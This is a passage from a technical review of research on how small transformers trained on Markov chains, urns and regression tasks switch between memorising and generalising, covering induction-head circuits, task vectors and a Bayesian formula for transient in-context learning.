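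| Memorise, using single counts | both chains fit equally well, so average 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Memorise, using pair counts | three switches favour the switching chain by 729 to 1 | 0.90 |

Memorising with pair counts needs very little evidence, but as in regression it does badly on anything outside the list.

To find out which strategy a network used, Park and colleagues shuffled the input, which preserves how often each state appears but destroys the information in pairs of consecutive states. They also tested networks on new chains and checked whether the predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn ones. Networks trained on few chains memorised them, and those trained on many generalised. With an intermediate number, networks first memorised, then generalised, then slowly returned to memorising.

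The experimenters then fitted a weighted mixture of the four strategies to each network's predictions, and the match was almost perfect. Although they fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, the weights also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. In a network trained on 64 chains, generalising from pair counts was the dominant strategy by about 1,000 steps, and memorising with pair counts then gradually replaced it. The loss on the training chains changed smoothly throughout, so it gave little sign of this switch.

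Park and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that claims about it may not hold in every setting. A mixture that reproduces a network's outputs does not show that the network contains a separate part for each strategy. But the researchers did find some evidence inside the networks. They could reconstruct the training chains from the perceptrons of networks that had memorised them, but not while a network was generalising from pair counts.

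### The memorising circuit and its task vector

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a circuit for each of the four strategies. They trained a two-layer network, with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron in each layer, on chains with 10 states. To find each circuit, they replaced the vector that one block passes to another with its average over many sequences and measured how much the prediction changed. The circuit consists of the connections where this replacement changed the prediction substantially.

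In both single-count circuits, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence to get the overall frequency of each state. In the generalising circuit, the first perceptron turns these frequencies directly into a prediction. In the memorising circuit, the network combines them with the current state, and the two perceptrons retrieve the probabilities of a stored chain.

With pair counts, the first attention layer reads the previous state in both circuits, and the difference lies in the second. The generalising circuit is a statistical induction head, which looks for earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorising circuit does no such matching. Its first perceptron encodes each neighbouring pair as a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second perceptron decodes the average together with the current state. In symbols,

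$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n),$$

where $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, $\lambda$ the encoder, $\psi$ the decoder and $\hat\pi_n$ the prediction for the next state. Gibson and colleagues call the average $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it identifies the chain that produced the sequence.

If the encoder only added a vector for the earlier state to a vector for the later one, sequences with different transitions could have the same average. For example, A B A B A switches at every step, while A A B B A switches at half of them. In both, two of the four pairs begin with A and two with B, and two end with A and two with B, so their averages would be identical. The perceptron distinguishes the sequences by giving each pair its own code, which explains why the circuit needs perceptrons as well as attention.

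To test whether the task vector controls the prediction, the experimenters ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one computed from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted the next state according to the other chain, although its input had not changed. The same replacement had a similar effect in the circuit that memorises with single counts.

The task vectors also became easier to tell apart during training. Identifying one chain from a list of 64 takes 6 bits, and the information in the vectors grew towards a maximum of this kind. Linear probes recovered the chains' posterior probabilities from the vectors better than they recovered the pair counts.

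This is some of the most direct evidence that a network can represent a Bayesian posterior internally, because researchers can read the posterior from the task vector, and changing the vector changes the prediction. But the replacement swaps one chain for another, so it does not test whether a small change in the vector shifts the prediction by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

The task vector also resembles the function vectors found in language models. Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet found a circuit that produces these vectors in language models, and the circuit in their small network is a candidate. They add that a recurrent network could implement this circuit, since it needs only a running average. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' LSTMs, which succeeded at recognising familiar concepts.

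### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues found two boundaries in the number of training chains:

| Chains in training | Strategies in order |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | generalise from single counts, memorise with single counts, memorise with pair counts |
| About 94 to 7,000 | generalise from single counts, generalise from pair counts, memorise with pair counts |
| More than about 7,000 | generalise from single counts, then from pair counts, apparently for good |

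At the lower boundary, the outcome depends on which circuit develops faster. An induction head forms in about the same number of steps however many chains are on the list, while memorising takes longer as the list grows. To see what happens when the two develop at similar speeds, the experimenters trained 64 networks on the same list of 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Few networks near the boundary ended up in between.

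Gibson and colleagues explain this with a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising one:

$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_{\text{mem}} + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_{\text{gen}}.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when the memorising circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the generalising circuit does. The training signal to the generalising circuit contains the factor $1-\vartheta$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 if $\vartheta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end. The formula is meant as an intuition, and the network need not contain a single number that acts as $\vartheta$.

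Two interventions support the explanation. One weakened the gradient on attention to the previous state, which slowed the induction head without changing how the network computes its predictions. The boundary moved to about twice as many chains. The other gave the second perceptron the identity of the chain, which sped up memorising and moved the boundary by a factor of about ten. The first is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning. The second also makes the task easier, because the network no longer has to work out the chain's identity from the sequence.

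The results agree with Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, which attributes the change from memorising to generalising to the relative speeds at which a network learns the two. Reddy is an author of both papers, so the newer one extends this account but is not an independent check of it.

Differences in speed may also explain the effect of network width. When Park and colleagues made their network four times wider, it needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from pair counts. A wider network can still form an induction head, so they suggest that it memorises faster and leaves the induction head less time to develop. Similarly, chains with only two states are so easy to memorise that the network almost never generalised from pair counts, even with 2,048 chains.

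### A limit on what the network can store

Between the two boundaries, the induction head forms first because memorising is slow. The network eventually memorises too, since this can still lower its training loss. In-context learning, in the sense of adapting to new chains, is therefore transient, as it was in the character task.

The upper boundary is harder to establish because no experiment can train a network forever. For lists of different lengths, Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the best generalising predictor, which is possible only with some memorising. The time grew approximately as

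$$\frac{1}{(K_2-K)^{2}},$$

where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ the boundary, which the fit put at about 7,000. They also estimated the fraction of chains that each network would eventually memorise. Above about 256 chains, this fraction declined steadily, and a straight line through the values reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are extrapolations.

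This type of growth could help explain a puzzle from regression, where the delay before networks returned to memorising grew slowly as the list grew to 1,024 tasks, but above the threshold they did not return to it at all. With a boundary at 7,000 chains, and ignoring an offset in the fit, going from 500 to 1,000 chains lengthens the delay by only 17%, while going from 6,000 to 6,500 quadruples it. Nobody has tested whether the regression networks follow the same formula.

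To find out what limits memorising, Gibson and colleagues reduced the memorising circuit to an encoder, an average and a decoder, and varied each part. A deeper encoder made almost no difference, but removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. The boundary also rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers, the size of a 10-by-10 transition matrix. Turning a task vector into the right probabilities thus seems harder for the network than recognising the chain.

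With a task vector of about 100 numbers or more and enough chains, the same circuit generalised almost optimally without an induction head. A vector that long can hold the transition statistics of the current sequence, which the decoder can then use. With few chains, the circuit memorised even when the vector was long enough to hold all the statistics. This kind of circuit can therefore either recognise old tasks or learn new ones, and finding a task vector in a network does not by itself show which of the two the circuit is doing.

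### Weak biases that tilt the plateau

Earlier toy models explained why an induction head forms abruptly by the way its parts depend on one another. Gibson and colleagues add an account of what starts the process. They studied a simplified attention-only network trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Two quantities turned out to matter most: $\delta$, the strength of attention to the previous state in the first layer, and $\beta$, the strength of the match in the second. On the plateau, where the network still uses single counts, both are near zero, and the loss is approximately

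$$L \approx L_0 - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta - c\,\beta\delta.$$

With only the product term, the plateau would be a saddle point. The loss would fall equally if $\beta$ and $\delta$ were both positive, which leads to an induction head, or both negative. The small terms with $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$, which come from the statistics of random chains, tilt the loss surface towards the induction head.

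The bias towards the previous state arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to where it was two steps earlier. With two states, a chain that switches with probability 0.9 returns after two steps with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, and so does a chain that switches with probability 0.1. The probability is as low as 0.5 only if the chain switches exactly half the time. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than the overall counts, even without any matching. For random chains with 10 states the advantage is smaller, and the corresponding constant in the theory is about 0.08.

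The bias towards matching arises before the first layer has learned to read the previous state, while that layer still averages all the states so far. Suppose B often follows A, and the current state is A. At a position that holds B, the state just before it was probably A, so A is slightly over-represented in that position's average. The second layer can use this excess to find states that tend to follow A. At position $i$, the excess is about $1/i$, because each state contributes only that share of the average. Over a sequence of $N$ states, these contributions add up to about $\log N$.

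Near the plateau, the two quantities therefore grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},$$

where $H_N = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains. The match grows faster, and the network stays on the plateau until $\beta$ and $\delta$ are large enough for the softmax to concentrate attention on a few positions. The loss then falls steeply. The sudden drop thus comes at the end of a slow, steady drift and does not depend on a lucky fluctuation.

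An experiment tested this by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removed the short-range bias. As the theory predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$, whose training signal now depended on $\beta$, grew with the square of time.

The softmax also matters in a theory of the induction circuit's first layer alone. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at every position. Their theory compares attention patterns by their posterior probability given the amount of training data. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern changes abruptly at about 300 training sequences, from a more diffuse pattern to attention to the previous token. With linear attention, the layer first learns to attend to all tokens equally and then shifts gradually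 to the previous one. Training with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, confirmed the transition.

This gives "phase change" a more exact meaning than it usually has in work on language models. Lavie and colleagues point out that a formula for how long a circuit takes to form cannot by itself show whether it forms abruptly or gradually, since both can take a well-defined time. Their own theory describes the effect of more data, and the effect of more time within a single training run could be different.

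### How sequence length affects formation time

In Gibson and colleagues' theory, the time to form an induction head is proportional to $N/\log N$ if the network trains only on the last prediction in each sequence. If it trains on every prediction, as language models do, the time is proportional to about $2N/(\log N)^2$. Measurements agreed with the $N/\log N$ law in the simplified network and in a two-layer transformer without its first perceptron.

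The theory assumes plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding, and Gibson and colleagues say that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings add effects it does not capture. They used a more sophisticated optimiser and position encoding in the main network, whose circuits they traced, so the law may not give the right time for that network.

Muşat and colleagues derived a much steeper dependence. Their network reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must output the label that was paired with it. They proved that the time to form an induction head grows as $N^2$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, the vectors for items and labels are orthogonal, only the three strengths that make up the circuit can change, and the repeated item always comes from the last pair.

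In their analysis, the network first learns to output whatever the second layer retrieves, which takes time proportional to $N$. It then learns the match, and finally learns to attend to the preceding item. The match is slow to learn because two weak signals multiply. Before training, the second layer gives only about $1/N$ of its attention to the correct label, and the first layer gives a similarly small share to the item that belongs to that label.

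These results can be compared with the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models trained on web text:

| Setting | Updates needed when the sequence doubles in length |
|---|---|
| Markov chains, last prediction only, from 256 to 512 states | about 1.8 times as many |
| Markov chains, every prediction, from 256 to 512 states | about 1.6 times as many |
| List of items and labels | about 4 times as many for long lists |
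| Web text | about 0.65 times as many |

The difference between the Markov chains and the list probably comes from how often the useful item recurs. In the list, the queried item appears only once, regardless of length. In a sequence of 256 states from a 10-state chain, the current state has appeared about 26 times on average, and this number grows with the sequence's length. The second layer's share of attention on useful positions therefore stays roughly constant, which removes one of the two factors of $1/N$. Useful positions early in the sequence also carry a stronger trace of the preceding state, which produces the logarithm. The list's only match is at the end, where the trace is weakest.

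The opposite trend in text is harder to explain. Longer sequences contain more repeated pairs and more predictions in both text and Markov chains, so the relevant difference may be the share of tokens that are repeats. With 10 states, almost every state is a repeat after the first few dozen positions, so a longer sequence hardly changes this share. In web text, the share is much higher in long stretches than in short ones, so a longer context makes copying useful for a larger part of the text, which could outweigh the longer search.

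The theories also leave out the randomness of training. They model the average gradient, which does not grow when a sequence contains more predictions. In real training, each update estimates that gradient from a limited sample, and the additional predictions in a longer context make the estimate less noisy. Adam could strengthen this effect because it rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradient, so a weak but consistent signal need not mean slow progress. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could vary sequence length and the share of repeated tokens independently, and train the same network with both plain gradient descent and Adam.

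## Predicting which strategy a network uses from its loss and its complexity

Park and colleagues described each of their Markov-chain networks as a mixture of strategies, but had to fit the mixture weights separately for each number of chains and each stage of training. Wurgaft and colleagues, including Park, replaced these fits with a formula that calculates the weights from the amount of training and the number of tasks. By their count, the older method would need more than 900 fitted numbers for many of their sets of networks, while the formula needs three.

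The goal was to explain why a network learns to generalise even though memorising gives a lower training loss, why it learns the true distribution of tasks rather than some other simplification, and why it often ends up memorising.

### Rational analysis applied to training

John R. Anderson introduced this approach in cognitive science as rational analysis. A researcher describes a learner's environment, goal and limitations, works out what an ideal learner with those limitations would do, and compares this with what the real learner does. For example, a courier with one day to learn a town benefits from learning the rule for numbering houses, while one who stays for years gains more from memorising the exceptions. Rational analysis predicts both strategies without describing the courier's brain.

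For a neural network, the environment is the training data and the goal is a low loss. The limitations come from the network's design and the training procedure. Wurgaft and colleagues assume two of them:

- Learning slows down as a power law. After $N$ training steps, the loss is about $L(\infty) + A/N^{\alpha}$, so each further step teaches the network less than the one before.
- Networks have a simplicity bias, which means that they favour solutions with short descriptions.

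Within a prompt, the memorising and generalising predictors each use Bayes' rule to infer the task from the examples. Over the course of training, an ideal learner would also use it to infer which of the two predictors suits the data.

### The formula

The network's predicted output is a weighted average of the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$:

$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

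The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor, and $\eta$ is the logarithm of its odds:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is the average loss of the generalising predictor minus that of the memorising predictor, measured on the training tasks. Loss is a negative log probability, so an ideal learner would add an average of $\Delta L$ to the log odds with each sample. A network learns less efficiently, so the formula replaces the number of samples with the smaller $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence.

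$K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs that compute the two predictors. A predictor's prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$, where $\beta$ sets how heavily the network penalises complexity. If $K_M$ is 10,000 and $K_G$ is 2,000, then with $\beta=1$ the prior odds against memorising are $2^{8000}$ to 1, which no realistic amount of training could overcome. With $\beta=0.2$, they are only about 3.3 to 1.

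A longer list of tasks makes memorising more complex and narrows the difference in loss. Carroll and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for linear regression. They measured complexity in the weights of trained networks and could not calculate it for an ideal predictor, so their account explained the pattern but did not predict the outputs.

### How more training tips the odds

Suppose a network has trained on two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and the first ball in a new sequence is red. The memorising predictor gives the mostly red urn a probability of 0.9, so its probability for another red ball is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour, so its probability for another red ball is $2/3$.

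Let $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\Delta L=0.02$, and let the complexity term be 4. These numbers are invented for the illustration.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Log odds | Weight of memorising | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 160,000 | 8 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The complexity term stays fixed while the evidence grows, so any lasting advantage in loss eventually outweighs it.

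### Tests in three settings

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on balls and urns, linear regression and a classification task. In the classification task, each sequence lists items labelled 0 or 1 and ends with a noisy version of one of them, which the network has to label. The memorising predictor ignores the list and compares the final item with every item stored from training. The generalising predictor compares the final item with the other items in the sequence and copies the label of the closest matches.

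The number of tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096. The researchers also varied the sequence length, the number of dimensions and the width of the perceptrons, which gave 72 sets of 11 training runs. For each set, they fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' predictions on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and tested the fit on the other 20%. They report an almost perfect match on both.

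To check the weights separately, they measured where each network stood between the two predictors. If $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions and $h$ now stands for the real network, its relative distance is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

This is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. The formula's weights tracked this measure closely, although the researchers had not fitted them to it. The table gives averages over all sets:

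| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of weight with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

The strongest part of this result is that the researchers calculated the loss difference and the program lengths from the predictors themselves, rather than fitting the effect of task number. The same three parameters then had to work for lists of very different lengths. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted that networks would memorise much too quickly, and without $\beta$, it penalised complexity far too heavily.

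The held-out test is less demanding than it may seem, because the formula mostly had to interpolate between fitted results from the same grid of conditions. The researchers also fitted the parameters separately for each set of runs. For example, networks with wider perceptrons memorised more, and their fitted $\beta$ was lower. The formula can describe this effect, but a researcher would have to train some wide networks first to estimate $\beta$. Finally, the tests used sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues name extending the formula to new tasks as an important next step.

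### Time to transience

The formula also gives the training time at which a network is halfway between generalising and memorising. Setting the log odds to zero gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the worked example, the halfway point comes at $(4/0.02)^2 = 40{,}000$ steps. If doubling the number of tasks raises the complexity term to 5 and lowers $\Delta L$ to 0.015, the halfway point moves to about 111,000 steps, 2.8 times as many. The time grows faster than the number of tasks because adding tasks raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, and the exponent magnifies both changes.

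Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on balls and urns. They trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, then one on 256 urns for 2 million steps and one on 512 urns for 10 million. The time to transience did grow faster than linearly, but the networks trained on 256 and 512 urns moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted.

The formula predicts that networks should eventually memorise completely, but with a constant learning rate they often stopped partway and kept a mixture of the two strategies. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the prediction, so Wurgaft and colleagues did this in the test of transience times. In linear regression, however, this worked when the learning rate first rose for 500 steps but failed when it rose for 5,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch as a departure from ideal Bayesian learning that their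 assumptions do not cover.

The faster-than-linear growth of $N^*$ is compatible with the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, in which the time until a network came closest to ridge regression grew only as about the square root of the number of tasks. That is the time at which a network begins to shift from generalising to memorising, while $N^*$ is the time at which it is halfway to memorising. A network can begin to shift early and then take very long to reach the halfway point.

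The two groups disagree more directly about long lists. Raventós and colleagues claimed that above their threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks refute this. In these runs, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one, so the relative distance rose.

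This weakens the claim without disproving it. The distance to ridge regression itself was still shrinking when training ended, as Raventós and colleagues would expect. Wurgaft and colleagues think it would eventually grow, perhaps after very long training. In their formula, $N^*$ is finite for any list on which memorising has the lower loss, but it can be so large that no one would ever observe the change. Gibson and colleagues instead estimate that the delay becomes infinite at about 7,000 Markov chains because the network can't store more, a limit that Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't include.

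### What the researchers supply

The formula compares only two predictors, both supplied by Wurgaft and colleagues. It therefore cannot explain why a network that fails to memorise learns the true distribution of tasks rather than some other simple rule, although this was one of the questions they set out to answer. They reply that alternatives, such as always predicting the average, soon describe the networks much worse than the two predictors do. This justifies leaving the alternatives out of the fit, but it does not explain why the networks stop behaving like them.

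The formula also leaves out the beginning of training. The weight of the memorising predictor can only rise during training, so the formula describes how a network leaves the generalising predictor but not how it gets there. The researchers apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors fits the network well, and they chose the cut-off by hand. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about this whole line of work, which describes inference once the alternatives are already available to the learner.

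The measure of complexity is harder to justify. No program can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so Wurgaft and colleagues used compressed file sizes instead. For each predictor, they compressed the Python code and any stored data, such as the list of urns, with four standard compression tools and kept the smallest result. They left out the software library that both predictors call. This treats all of the library's operations as equally easy, although some may be much harder for a transformer to carry out.

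The measure failed in three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items. Networks trained on few items memorised them, but the formula did not strongly favour memorising because the two predictors had almost the same loss and file size. Multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in these conditions improved the fit, but the formula still gave memorising too little weight for some short lists. Memorising a few items is apparently much easier for a transformer than comparing items within a sequence, and file size does not capture this difference. Wurgaft and colleagues call the assumed link between program length and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation.

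They also say explicitly that their account is not about circuits. A network could match the weighted average with two separate circuits or with one circuit whose output changes gradually. They see the formula's accurate predictions as evidence that the abstraction is sound, and its generality as an advantage, since transience also appears in networks that never form an induction head. But these predictions are about outputs, and they would be better evidence about the cause if the formula also predicted what happens when an experimenter changes a solution's complexity while keeping its loss the same.

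### Differences between seeds and between learning speeds

The formula gives one weight for each combination of training time and number of tasks. Two networks that differ only in their random seed should therefore behave alike, and near the boundary both should mix strategies. But in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, networks trained on the same 94 chains mostly either formed an induction head early or did not form one.

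One could instead read the posterior as the chance that a given network adopts a strategy. A weight of 0.5 would then mean that half the networks memorise and half generalise. This would explain the split between seeds, but it would conflict with the results of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which single networks gave intermediate predictions. Their runs differ in the number of tasks, so they are poorly suited to showing how much seeds matter.

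The effect of changing one circuit's speed is harder for the formula to explain. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the part of training that builds the induction head, the boundary moved to about twice as many chains, although the loss and program length of both predictors stayed the same. Refitting $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ might reproduce the new boundary, but they describe how fast the network learns overall, and the formula has no term for slowing only one strategy. It would be reasonable to count the slowed circuit as more complex for this particular learner, but complexity would then depend on the training procedure, and file size could not measure it.

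The two accounts may apply to different stages of training. In the balls-and-urns task, the generalising predictor needs only counts, which a one-layer network learns quickly, so both strategies are available early. Generalising from pairs of states requires an induction head, which forms late and abruptly, so the network can memorise before it is able to generalise. The formula therefore suits the later return to memorising better than the lower boundary, which depends on how quickly each strategy is learned. Gautam Reddy is an author of both papers.

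Wurgaft and colleagues expected their model to extend easily to Park's four strategies. The differences between seeds suggest that it would also need a term for how quickly each circuit forms. It might need a further term for how one strategy affects another's development, because the formula includes only each predictor's own loss and complexity. In the character task of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning emerged quickly only because a rival strategy was developing at the same time.

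### Extensions and rivals since 2025

No independent group appears to have refitted the formula to a new set of networks. The 2026 work tests its ingredients instead.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, examine the trade-off between loss and complexity in image classification. Their ideal learner describes the labels of $N$ images in as few bits as possible. It pays a fixed cost for the model and a further cost for each label that the model predicts imperfectly, so it should choose the model with the lowest

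$$\text{model cost} + N \times \text{average excess cost per label}.$$

As in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, more data favour the more complex model.

In a test by Marty and colleagues, a network must judge whether a handwritten digit is less than or greater than 5. Each image has three clues: the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark. Colour is easy to use but unreliable. Watermarks can be very informative, but the network has to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use them. The researchers report that networks switch between clues in the order that the compression theory predicts. The change from learning the shape to relying on memorised watermarks resembles the move from generalising to memorising in the other tasks.

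They estimate the model's complexity with prequential coding, which roughly adds up the extra prediction error a learner makes before it has learned the model. This method ties complexity to a particular learner, which avoids one weakness of file size. It may also make the explanation less independent, because it measures complexity by observing how hard the model is to learn. Their experiments vary the amount of data in a classification task and so do not test the predicted times to transience.

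It is also unclear where the simplicity bias comes from. In the setting studied by *Learning Source Structure* (2026), transformers prefer simpler explanations of a single sequence because of the distribution of training tasks, not the architecture. A simple family of explanations spreads its probability over fewer parameters, so Bayes' rule favours it until the sequence is long enough to justify a richer one. This result concerns inference within a prompt, so it does not show where a bias during training comes from. But it does mean that a simplicity preference in a trained network's answers is not by itself evidence of a bias in the architecture.

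Bigelow and colleagues, again including Wurgaft, applied part of the formula to large language models. In their equation for when a model starts answering in character, the evidence also grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, but $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues had suggested such an extension because in-context learning can be viewed as a kind of optimisation. The equation's success supports the idea that each additional example adds less evidence. It does not test the complexity term, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the prior odds instead of calculating them from program lengths.

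The main rival is Turnbull and Simon's kernel account, in which the generalising solution is an incomplete version of the memorising one. They stress that they derive transience from the learning theory of kernels without fitting curves to training runs. They also propose an answer to a question the two-predictor formula leaves open, namely which simplification a network should learn first and why it resembles the true distribution. They point out that the same tension arises in image generators. A generator that fully optimised its training objective could only reproduce training images, so generators produce new images only because they fall short of that optimum.

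The formula may also fail to predict some of their transformer results. Half of a symmetric list of tasks determines the other half, so its shortest description should be about half as long as an ordinary list's. If the difference in loss is similar for both kinds of list, the formula predicts that networks will memorise symmetric lists sooner, but the networks memorised them later or not at all. Turnbull and Simon did not calculate the formula's terms for these lists, and ordinary compression software might miss the symmetry. Fitting $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the ordinary lists and using them to predict the results for the symmetric ones would show whether program length or the statistics of the task list better explains when a transformer memorises.
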